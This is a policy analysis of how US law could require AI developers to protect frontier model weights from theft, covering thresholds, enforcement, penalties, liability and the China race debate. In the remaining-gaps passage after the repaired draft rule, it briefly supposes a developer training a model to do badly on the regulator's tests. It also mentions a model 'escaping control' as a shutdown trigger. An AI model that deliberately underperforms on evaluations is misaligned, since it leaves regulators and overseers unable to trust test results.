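A statute could reasonably require more for weights than for insights, because an official can check where the copies of a file are but can't list the ideas in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a company that might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. For insights, the law could instead require a developer to record which ones it considers sensitive and who knows them, and to protect those at ISL3. This duty would be weaker than the one for weights, because the developer would choose what goes on the list. It would also need exceptions for published research and for staff who report wrongdoing.

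### When the duties begin

The law firm Cravath lists several ways to decide which models a rule covers: scores on capability tests, revenue, number of users, types of use, number of parameters (roughly, weights) and training compute. Several existing laws rely on compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with both capability and risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that governments often learn what a model can do only after its training, when someone could already have stolen it, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts.

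GPT-5 is a difficult case for this approach. The research group Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. New post-training methods made this possible. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training. With total spending cut by a factor of about nine, a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train under the old method would take about 3.3 × 10^25 under the new one, well below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

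Epoch AI reports that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models would have stayed below about 6 × 10^25. If both estimates are right, a rule that protected only models above 10^26 FLOP would have missed many of the models a spy would most want to steal. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. That would bring the leading models back over the threshold, but the largest model still wouldn't always be the best one to steal. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of its rivals without clearly outperforming them.

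It is also unclear which compute to count. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. Counting only the final training run also leaves out experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar gap at DeepSeek, which reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of its V3 model, while outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million.

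*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. They warn that a rule based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and that its criteria may be hard to update. Regulating companies also makes sense for security, because one network often holds many models, experiments and insights. Annual spending on compute for AI research and training is a better way to choose the companies than revenue, since a new developer with billions from investors could train a leading model before selling anything. A company also couldn't avoid the rule by making its final training run smaller.

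Regulators can't tell from a company's size how much protection each of its models needs. A rule has to consider what the model can do, although that is hard to test. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set the capability thresholds above which a model needs SL5. That makes sense in a voluntary standard, but if a legislature copied the definition, each company could decide whether the law applied to it. The regulator should choose the tests, and a company should have to treat a new model as dangerous until it has passed them.

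All of these duties should begin before release, because the weights exist from the first day of training and a model that does AI research inside the company may be most valuable before any customer sees it. Baseline protection should start with the training run, and the higher level should start before the developer first uses the model for its own research. Compute can still serve as an early warning. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter that leads to further scrutiny, with a way to update the threshold.

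#### Smaller developers

Security has large fixed costs, so a rule can hurt small companies more than large ones. If a set of controls cost $50 million a year, it would add 5% to a $1 billion annual budget and 50% to a $100 million one. Mitch and colleagues found evidence of this in other industries. Small medical practices struggled to complete the risk assessments that American health privacy law requires, and many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees described security rules as a barrier to defence work.

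Belfield replies that only a few companies can train frontier models, and that for them compliance would be a small fraction of the total cost. This is convincing only if the threshold is high enough. In one plan that Mitch and colleagues outline, the middle tier begins at 10^23 FLOP and requires a yearly audit. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $78 million, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $390,000 at the same price per FLOP. Developers in the tier below must meet the plan's baseline controls, which could be similar to SL3. Read literally, the plan would require a very small start-up to defend itself against organised crime, although it is also limited to models above a risk threshold. These tiers are illustrations, but they show how easily a drafter can set a threshold too low.

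A spending threshold of several hundred million dollars a year would exempt nearly all small companies. A few of them might still build a model worth stealing, so the regulator would need the power to apply the requirements to individual companies below the threshold. A company that could not afford the controls could keep its weights at a site that already meets the standard.

#### Open-weight developers

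A duty of secrecy matters until publication even for a company that intends to publish its weights, because a thief could take the model while the developer was testing it, or tamper with it before millions of people downloaded it. The EU's Code of Practice sensibly keeps its security duties in force until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public.

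If open models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, the exemption would limit how long each model needs strong protection. But the regulator would need to define "less capable" carefully, because a model might be worse than a public one at most tasks but much better at finding flaws in software. The exemption should apply only when a public model matches the protected one on every ability that worries the regulator.

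The duty should end only when the developer publishes the weights. If it ended when the developer announced a release, a company could announce one and keep postponing it. But requiring SL4 for a model that anyone can download in three months would waste money, so a rule could allow SL3 for up to 90 days before publication. When the 90 days end, the developer would have to publish the weights, delete them or move them to a site that meets SL4.

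Any rule that requires companies to secure their model weights also gives them an incentive to publish the weights, because publishing avoids the cost of security. China could then download them. A security standard can't remove this incentive, so a government that was worried enough would have to restrict publication itself, which is far more contested.

### How to word the requirement

The same aim can lead to very different rules. Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for industries such as chemicals, nuclear power and payment cards, and they distinguish prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements. The examples below apply each type to model weights.

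| Form | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Staff must use a physical security key to log in to any system that holds weights | Companies tick the box and neglect what the list leaves out |
| Outcome-based | The developer must prevent foreign states from copying the weights | Nobody can tell whether the company has succeeded |
| Risk-tiered | Models above 10^26 FLOP need SL4, and smaller ones need SL3 | A dangerous model falls in the lower tier |

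Prescriptive rules are the easiest to follow. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for handling classified information were easier to understand because they left little room for interpretation. Others found such rules too rigid. A requirement to fence a site, for instance, makes little sense for a university laboratory that keeps dangerous chemicals in the middle of an open campus.

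A common objection to regulating security is that the law will freeze today's controls while attackers move on. This is a real danger with AI, and outcome-based rules don't remove it, because they rely on guidance to explain what is good enough, and that guidance can become outdated like any list of controls. For example, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, and let each facility choose how to meet them. An independent review found that the government hadn't reviewed or updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some facilities no longer found it relevant.

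The payment card industry's standard partly solves this problem. It lists detailed controls but lets a company use a different method if it can show that the method achieves the same objective. A similar rule for model weights would let a developer replace an outdated control without waiting for a regulator. A careless developer could also use the rule to argue for weaker controls, so developers should have to prove that their alternatives are at least as strong.

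A mostly prescriptive rule suits SL3, since many of its controls are familiar and a company either has them or doesn't. A fixed list is less reliable against states, because they look for whatever it omits. For that threat, the rule needs to specify an attacker to defend against and a test to pass, with the list as a minimum. Mitch and colleagues propose a similar mix, with baseline controls for all developers and required outcomes for those with the riskiest models.

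### Who else holds the weights

A developer often keeps copies of its model weights in buildings it doesn't own. A rule can bind the cloud provider directly, or it can forbid the developer to use a provider that doesn't meet the security requirements. The draft SL5 standard takes the second approach, with requirements that pass from the developer to its suppliers and their subcontractors. Contracts work well with a small supplier, but a developer that depends on one of the largest cloud companies for its chips may have little power to demand changes or inspections. A rule that binds the provider directly doesn't depend on the developer's bargaining power.

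A provider's duties should depend on whether it hosts covered weights, not on the size of its data centre. An executive order by President Biden, since revoked, used a size threshold for reporting. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, it covered single data centres with very fast internal networks and a capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second, enough in theory to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Fenwick notes that developers are learning to spread training across sites, which might avoid such rules. A much smaller building can also hold a complete model. Contractors who test models or repair servers should have duties too, in proportion to their access to the weights.

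Chip makers usually don't hold a customer's weights, but developers can't reach the highest security levels without features that only chip makers can add. A law could require these features in chips for covered sites from a set date. That would give chip makers a reason to include them even if no single customer ordered enough chips to justify the work.

An American law has limited power over a foreign data centre, but it can bind the developer that sends weights there. The law should require the same level of security everywhere and treat the host country's government as a possible attacker. Belfield suggests that governments could also make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on following security rules. That condition could bind operators abroad if they couldn't easily get comparable chips elsewhere.

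### Dates and revision

A single deadline is risky when some measures take years. If the law requires SL4 by 2030, a company could do nothing until 2029 and then truthfully say that no suitable chips exist. Interim milestones would reveal the delay earlier. For example, if a law takes effect in January 2027 and new chip features take three years, the developer should have an agreement with a chip maker during 2027, isolated storage for its weights by the start of 2029, and the new chips by the start of 2030.

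Even this may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, two years before the chips would arrive. The law therefore needs an interim rule for any model that becomes dangerous before then. The rule could limit how many sites and people have access to the weights, which a developer can do without new hardware. This would restrict the company's use of its best model at an awkward time, but less severely than banning the model until 2030.

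Attack methods change faster than the resources of a leading intelligence service, so a statute can specify the attacker that developers must defend against and leave the controls to an annex that the regulator reviews every year. The annex should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical facility security standards expire in 2023, and the agency responsible can no longer enforce them.

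### A worked example

A first attempt at a rule might have four clauses. The dates and numbers here are only illustrative.

1. This rule applies to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.
2. From 1 January 2028, the developer must apply the SL3 controls in the annex to the model's weights.
3. From 1 January 2030, the developer must be able to stop 100 specialists with one year, $10 million and the support of a state from stealing the weights.
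4. An independent team must try to steal the weights once a year. The developer complies if the team fails.

This requirement includes baseline controls, a specified attacker to defend against, a test and dates. It is stricter than any current American law, but a company could still meet it without making its model weights hard to steal.

The company could make its best model with less pre-training and more post-training to stay below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. For a model above the threshold, it could secure only the final file and leave last week's checkpoint on a research server, claiming that "the model's weights" meant the finished version. It could also send a copy to a cloud provider that the rule doesn't bind.

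The test is the weakest part of the requirement. The company could hire five testers for two weeks, tell its staff when to expect them, and forbid the testers to approach employees. The testers would do about two and a half person-months of work, compared with 1,200 for the attacker in clause 3. They would probably fail, so the company would comply with the requirement.

A longer test wouldn't be enough on its own, because if an attacker has a 50% chance of success, the company passes a single realistic test half the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 20%, an inspector would need to see 14 independent attacks fail in a row. At $10 million each, those attacks would cost $140 million. It is cheaper to start the testers partway in, with advantages that a state could plausibly obtain, and see how far each advantage takes them. This shows where the defences are weak, though it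 can't give an exact probability of theft.

A repaired version closes these gaps:

1. **Developers.** This rule applies to any company that, with its affiliates, spends more than $500 million a year on compute for AI research and training. The regulator may add a company whose model performs as well as a covered model on the regulator's tests.
2. **Weights.** Covered weights include every checkpoint, compressed copy and adapted copy of a model, and the keys that decrypt them. The duty begins when training begins. It ends when the developer publishes the weights, securely deletes every copy, or shows that a public model matches the model on all of the regulator's tests.
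3. **Baseline.** From 1 January 2028, the developer must apply the SL3 controls in the annex, or alternatives that it proves are at least as strong.
4. **Attacker.** From 1 January 2030, the developer must probably be able to stop 100 specialists with one year, $10 million, the support of a state and the help of one employee. This clause covers any model that passes the regulator's threshold for AI research or cyberattacks, and any new model until tests show that it doesn't. Before that date, the developer may keep such a model at no more than two sites.
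5. **Test.** At least twice a year, without warning to staff, independent testers must start from positions that the regulator chooses, such as control of an employee's account, a hidden device in the data centre or a software flaw with no available fix. The developer fails if any tester reaches the weights, or if it takes more than 24 hours to detect one who has passed the first layer of defence. After a failure, it must fix the weakness and repeat the test.
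6. **Hosts.** Any company that holds covered weights for the developer must meet clauses 3 to 5. The developer may not send weights to a host, in any country, that doesn't.
7. **Milestones.** The developer must have an agreement for suitable chips by the end of 2027, and working isolated storage by 1 January 2029.
8. **Revision.** The regulator must review the annex and its tests every year. The existing versions stay in force until new ones replace them.

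The repaired rule is longer and costs more to follow, and some gaps remain. A developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's tests, or split its spending among companies that don't legally count as affiliates. The rule protects only weights, so a spy could still steal the training methods. Clause 4 depends on the word "probably", which no test can settle precisely. A company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a new defence is as strong as the old one, and someone with enough technical knowledge would have to decide.

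## Choosing who enforces the standard, and how

Someone has to check whether developers meet a security standard and act when they don't. That could be a federal agency, a government customer, an industry body or the developers themselves. Mitch and colleagues compared these four arrangements in their 2025 RAND study.

### The evidence behind the comparison

Between January and March 2025, Mitch and colleagues held 17 interviews with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They combined these interviews with their case studies of security rules in other American industries. (They write that they reviewed seven such regimes, but list eight.)

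The interviews coincided with a change of administration, and some officials were reluctant to take part. Few participants were current employees of AI companies, so the study is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a rule. A more basic limit is that there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. The cases show whether companies followed the rules but not how many thefts the rules prevented, so Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which kind of regime protects best.

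### What failed in other industries

A blackout in 1965 cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The electricity industry responded with voluntary reliability rules, run by a body now called NERC. Some companies didn't fully follow the rules, so NERC asked Congress for the authority to enforce them. Congress granted it in 2005, after an even larger blackout. The industry had relied on voluntary rules for decades, even though everyone could see when the grid failed. The theft of a model isn't visible in the way a blackout is, so voluntary rules for AI could fail for longer before anyone noticed.

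Letting companies certify their own security can fail, as it did with defence contractors. The Pentagon let them attest that they met its cybersecurity rules, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that they didn't consistently meet them. Some lacked multifactor login, which RAND requires even at SL1. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

The American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators enforcing it fell by 30%, at one point to 60, or one for about 17,000 organisations, while complaints and breaches rose. An AI regulator with 60 investigators could assign 12 to each of the five large American developers. It is therefore more likely to lack people with the right skills than to have too few staff.

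Slow approval can lead people to bypass the process. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, fell so far behind that some agencies used services it hadn't certified. A bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30 more, and let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline. This would protect developers from delays, but an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default.

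The rules for chemical sites went out of date, and Congress then let them lapse. They had required sites to screen staff and visitors against a terrorist watchlist, and this screening had identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who were seeking access.

These cases aren't a fair sample of regulation, because government auditors write more about programmes that go wrong. Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. A plant needs a licence to operate, and the regulator can suspend or revoke it, so no company can ignore the rules and stay in business.

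### Four ways to run a standard

Mitch and colleagues rate their options as follows.

| Option | Who runs it | Who must comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
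| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and experts | Developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | No single body | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, and "high" security is relative. The binding option aims at roughly SL3 to SL4, which might stop a state's routine operations but not a top-priority one.

#### Binding federal standards

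Congress would pass a law giving a Commerce Department institute the power to set requirements for developers, inspect them and punish violations. The institute would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Each developer of the riskiest models would write a security plan, and the institute would approve the plan and check that the developer followed it. Of the four options, only this one covers developers that don't want to take part. That is a strong argument for it if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma over security.

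#### Authorisation for federal use

Under this option, the government would buy only from developers that meet its standard. The White House could start this with a policy memo, without waiting for Congress. The required level would depend on the data the model handles: SL1 to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data, and SL5 for secret intelligence. The top tier is stricter than the binding option. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, so at first either no developer would qualify for that tier or the government would have to grant exceptions.

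This option would also close a gap. Agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of federal controls to the systems where they build those models.

The option's power depends on how much a company wants the contracts. Suppose federal sales make up 2% of a company's $40 billion yearly revenue, or $800 million, and yield $400 million in profit. The company would do better to give up the contracts than to accept controls that cost it more than $400 million a year, including losses from delay. It could also sell only to agencies whose work falls in the lowest tier.

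#### Industry certification

A consortium would write the standard, approve outside auditors and publish a list of certified models. Its members know which controls work and which just cause delay, so they might get more protection for the same money. But they could set a weak standard to keep members from leaving, and the consortium's strongest sanction would be to withdraw a certificate and say so publicly.

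Mitch and colleagues argue that industry bodies in other sectors depend on government powers to enforce their rules. That is true of the power grid but doubtful for payment cards, because card networks can impose the rules on merchants by contract. The nearest equivalents to card networks in AI are the companies that supply chips and data centres, but some of them build competing models.

#### Voluntary cooperation

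The government would help developers without requiring anything of them. It could share intelligence about attackers, test their defences, vet staff and help write technical standards. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found no detailed standard for several important ones, such as monitoring how software interacts with the weights. Writing these standards would also help prepare for a binding rule, because an inspector can't easily enforce a measure that nobody has defined.

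#### What is politically possible

The United States currently relies on voluntary cooperation. The White House accord of September 2026 is one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that nothing released so far gives the president's new AI task force a role in enforcing the accord, and that the president has ruled out federal AI regulation. The accord's outside audits go beyond self-attestation, but nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the accord, as was the case with the power grid's rules before 2005.

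Binding standards need an act of Congress. Democrats won majorities in the November 2026 elections, but the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain under divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. It would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Another bill does deal with protecting models, but its standards would be voluntary and mainly concern distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Most of these proposals focus on what models can do and on reporting incidents, not on how hard the weights are to steal.

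### Finding out whether a developer complies

Mitch and colleagues' binding option would combine four methods that detect different failures: incident reports, audits, government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and protection for whistleblowers.

#### Incident reports

A developer would have to report a serious incident, such as unauthorised access or data theft, within 72 hours of discovering it. A quick report lets the government warn other developers while the same attacker may still be inside their networks. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a federal bill that would allow seven days. The bill explicitly covers the theft of model weights, which the state laws mostly leave out.

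Neither deadline helps with a theft the company never notices. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's copying, and a 72-hour clock would have started only then. Mitch and colleagues would therefore also require quarterly reports on minor incidents and how quickly the company detected them. If four developers each reported dozens of attempted intrusions and the fifth reported none, the regulator would have good reason to inspect the fifth.

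#### Audits

An auditor can check whether the controls in a security plan exist and are switched on. How much an audit proves depends on how far the auditor has to take the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels on this basis. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so a good audit today is more likely to find honest mistakes than deception.

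Audit findings also go out of date quickly. A company can change its software or open a new data centre the week after the auditors leave, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that conclusions should lapse when their assumptions stop being true, and that automated monitoring should cover the parts that change fastest. Automated checks can fail too. When researchers tested the scanners that certify payment card security, some missed known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses had received certificates.

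If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, it can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose an official body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but this proposal would constrain auditors as well as developers.

#### Government penetration tests

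A penetration test can reveal an open route to the weights that is recorded as closed in every document. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two to three months. A team from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, instead spent eight months testing a single civilian agency while imitating a foreign state. Some government testers can also use classified intelligence about Chinese and Russian methods, which commercial teams lack.

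Few such testers exist. The military's teams struggle to hire and keep staff, and cuts in early 2025 reduced CISA's. A draft law described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That would pay for ten full imitations of a routine state operation at $10 million each, or two a year for each large developer. This limit is another reason to start the testers partway through an attack. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked specifications for top-level testing as the second most cost-effective priority in the field.

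Developers may not want an intelligence agency to have a list of their weaknesses. This worry is reasonable, because Chinese groups have obtained flaws the NSA was keeping secret and might obtain such a list too. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the testers work. These exercises help find and repair flaws, but they don't show whether the defenders would have noticed a real attack.

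#### Whistleblowers

Staff may be the only people who can report that a company turns its controls on only for inspections. Under RAND's plan, they could go to the regulator in confidence, and a credible report could lead to an audit. Confidential reporting costs little and needs no special equipment. It would also give an employee with sensitive information a lawful alternative to going to an outside review group.

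But employees can report only what they know. They won't notice a skilled intruder the security team has missed, and at higher security levels each employee sees less of the company. Some reports will also be mistaken, so the regulator needs inspectors who can check them.

### How large a penalty has to be

In RAND's illustrative schedule, fines for systemic or wilful failures start at $10 million and grow by, for example, $5 million a day until the company fixes the problem. The schedule caps total fines at a share of annual revenue. Mitch and colleagues suggest 2%, which would be $800 million for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue.

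Such a company takes in about $110 million a day. The table compares this with the daily cost of several sanctions. Two come from the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on emergency shutdowns described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

| Sanction | Cost per day | Share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for violating the Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million | 1.8% |
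| RAND's fine for a critical violation | $5 million | 4.6% |
| Fine for defying a shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act | Up to $20 million | 18% |
| Ban on all sales | $110 million | 100% |

Whether a fine of $5 million a day is enough depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, or $11 million a day, and half of that is profit. By skipping required controls, the company could release the model 60 days early and earn about $329 million in extra profit. Fines for all 60 days would come to $310 million, slightly less than the extra profit.

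RAND's plan is more lenient than that. The regulator would usually give the company a list of repairs and a deadline, such as 30 days for critical failures, and fine it only if it missed the deadline. If the regulator caught the company on the first day, fines would cover only the second 30 days and total $160 million. A company that released 30 days early and then fixed everything on time would pay no fine and keep about $164 million. It is fair to give companies time to repair honest mistakes, and the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied mostly reserve punishment for serious or repeated violations. But a company that knowingly released a model without the required controls should get no grace period.

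The cap creates a different problem, because fines would reach $800 million after 158 days and the company could then leave the failure unrepaired without paying more in fines.

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose a standard required a company to spend $816 million on security, the best amount for society in the worked example of the Gordon-Loeb model. A company that spent only the $123 million it prefers would gain $554 million, after allowing for its higher risk of theft. A fine of $800 million would deter it only if the chance of having to pay were above 69%. If the fine were 4% of revenue, the maximum in the EU's data protection law, a 35% chance would be enough.

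Combining several detection methods catches more failures. Suppose incident reports would reveal a serious failure 30% of the time, audits 40%, penetration tests 50% and whistleblowers 20%. Reports and audits together would catch 58% of failures, too few for the $800 million fine to deter, while all four methods would catch 83%. These combined rates would be lower if the methods tended to miss the same failures, as they might when a company deliberately hides something.

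#### Suspending training or sales

RAND's plan also lets the regulator halt training or deployment until the company fixes a critical failure. If a $1 billion training run takes 100 days, each day of suspension leaves $10 million worth of computing unused, unless the company can put the chips to other work. Delaying the new model would cost another $5.5 million a day in lost profit. The combined loss of $15.5 million a day is about three times RAND's daily fine and has no cap. Because the suspension lasts until the failure is fixed, the company has a strong reason to fix it quickly.

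A regulator may hesitate to halt training at the country's leading developer, and the company may count on that. Short suspensions with published conditions would be a more believable threat than an open-ended ban. A suspension would leave the existing weights on the same badly protected machines, so the order should also require the company to move them or take them offline.

Developers would probably resist such a power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Poor protection against spies would rarely meet that test.

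### Making developers pay for the harm

A legislature could let victims sue developers for harm done with stolen weights, rather than prescribe security measures. In theory this deals with the externality directly and lets the developer look for the cheapest way to prevent a theft. The main objection is that victims could seldom prove their case. They would have to learn that the attacker used a stolen model, trace it to a particular developer and, under ordinary negligence law, show that the developer had been careless.

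In the worked example, a theft costs outsiders $48 billion. If someone noticed 30% of thefts and victims could trace the harm in half of those cases, the developer would expect to pay 15% of that cost, or an average of $7.2 billion per theft. Its best level of security spending would rise from $123 million to about $321 million, still well below the $816 million that would be best if it bore the full cost. Even this assumes that the developer could pay the full $48 billion whenever it lost in court, a sum larger than a year's revenue for the company in the penalty example.

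Liability could also discourage a company from looking for thefts, since it won't be held liable for one that nobody discovers. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor and report. Compulsory insurance would help with harm that the company couldn't pay for, and would give the insurer a reason to inspect the company. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require explicit cover from developers that sell to governments. But an insurer would find it as hard as a regulator to estimate the chance of a theft by a state, and might refuse to cover such a large loss.

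### Paying developers to be secure

A government could instead pay for part of the protection, since the public gets most of the benefit. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (August 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold proposes something close to this and describes the spending as a joint investment by government and industry instead of a regulatory burden. Government funding would also reduce developers' worry about losing ground to rivals, to the extent that they worry about the expense rather than the delay.

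The main objection to subsidies is that taxpayers would pay wealthy companies for security they would have bought anyway. If the government covered half of all security spending in the worked example, the total that is best for the company would rise from $123 million to $195 million. The government would pay about $97 million for only $72 million in additional security. To raise the total to $816 million, it would have to cover 96% of the cost, because the company bears only 4% of the harm.

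The government would also have to decide which costs count as security. A guarded building protects the weights, but the company needs a building anyway, and would have a strong incentive to classify as much of its cost as possible as security.

A subsidy is easier to defend when it pays for things that no developer would buy alone, such as a tamper-proof module for weights that all developers could use. It could also pay for tests and staff vetting that only the government can provide. Developers may still not adopt what the public has paid for, so a subsidy works best when it makes a binding standard cheaper to meet.

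### Putting the weights under government protection

Arnold would go further for the most dangerous models. He wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats these models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Intermediate-risk models would face lighter rules, and low-risk models would remain unregulated. He doesn't think a full Manhattan Project is necessary.

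The case for government custody is strongest at SL5, where a developer would need counterintelligence and equipment that a private company can't get. But government custody doesn't guarantee security, as the theft of the federal government's background check records showed. Formal clearances would also exclude researchers who aren't US citizens, and the agency that handles them already has a backlog.

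Secrecy is one of the main drawbacks. Classification would stop researchers from publishing, limit audits to people with clearances, and expose employees who disclosed wrongdoing to criminal charges. A badly run programme could then hide its failures more easily than a company can. Arnold, who has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, still thinks disclosure alone can't stop foreign spies. He is probably right, but his argument supports secrecy only for the weights and their defences.

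Concentration of power is a more serious objection. If the government controlled access to the most capable models, a few officials could decide who used them and for what. Those officials might use the models to watch political opponents or plan military action, with few outsiders aware of it. Private ownership also gives a few people great power, but companies have competitors and governments can regulate them, whereas a single secret government programme would have fewer checks.

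Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites, beginning with a pilot project. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. With more partners, more people could object if the models were misused, but more people could also leak them.

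These dangers are easier to accept for the few models that need SL5 than for every frontier model. A law could limit government custody to those few, and let courts and cleared inspectors who don't answer to the president examine how officials use those models. It could also require Congress to renew the arrangement every few years, provided that the weights stay protected if Congress fails to renew it, as happened with the rules for chemical sites.

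## Whether a high standard helps or hurts against China

Any binding standard would slow American developers somewhat. Supporters and opponents of a strict standard often both argue that America must stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether it is more likely to lose its lead through theft or delay.

### Two ways to lose a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for strict security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He considers security measures that slow research by 10%. No company wants to adopt them alone, but he argues that the United States would gain if all of them did, because a lead that grows at 90% of its old speed is better than losing the whole lead to Chinese theft. He also expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually, which would delay companies more if they had to build defences against a state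 from nothing than if they had tightened security step by step.

Aschenbrenner wants the lead partly for safety, because a country that was one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, could spend an extra six months making sure that a very powerful system was safe. Brundage points out that nobody can govern a technology that can't be kept in one place. This similarly implies that a government can't choose to use its lead cautiously if a spy can end that lead overnight.

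The opposing view is that America could lose its lead gradually, through rules that bind its own companies but not China's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of this argument to rebut it. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style regulation. Google warned of "costs and delays" that would let adversaries gain ground. These statements concern AI regulation in general, and hardly anyone argues that developers should have weak security. But the worry applies to security too, because air gaps and queues for staff vetting also take up researchers' time.

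Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies substantially, and that being first adds more security than rushing takes away. He disputes all three. On Stanford's measure, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. In a pilot of NIST's AI risk framework, 67% of participating companies said it streamlined their internal reviews. Abiri also argues that racing without safeguards spreads dangerous abilities to adversaries. Chinese companies face rules too, and regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment.

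His evidence on delay is weak support for a strict security standard. A shared framework can make a company's reviews quicker, but researchers still lose time waiting for someone to approve their code. If the lead will disappear within months whatever anyone does, as his other evidence suggests, there is little reason to sacrifice safety for it, but also little reason to slow research to protect it. Some of the spread he describes does come from weak security, as in his examples of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, so the lead might last longer if companies leaked less.

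### When security is worth the delay

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much delay would be worth accepting for better security. Suppose America is 6 months ahead of China and a theft would erase that lead. If the chance of a theft over the next 12 months is 50% under present security, America's expected lead at the end of that period is 3 months.

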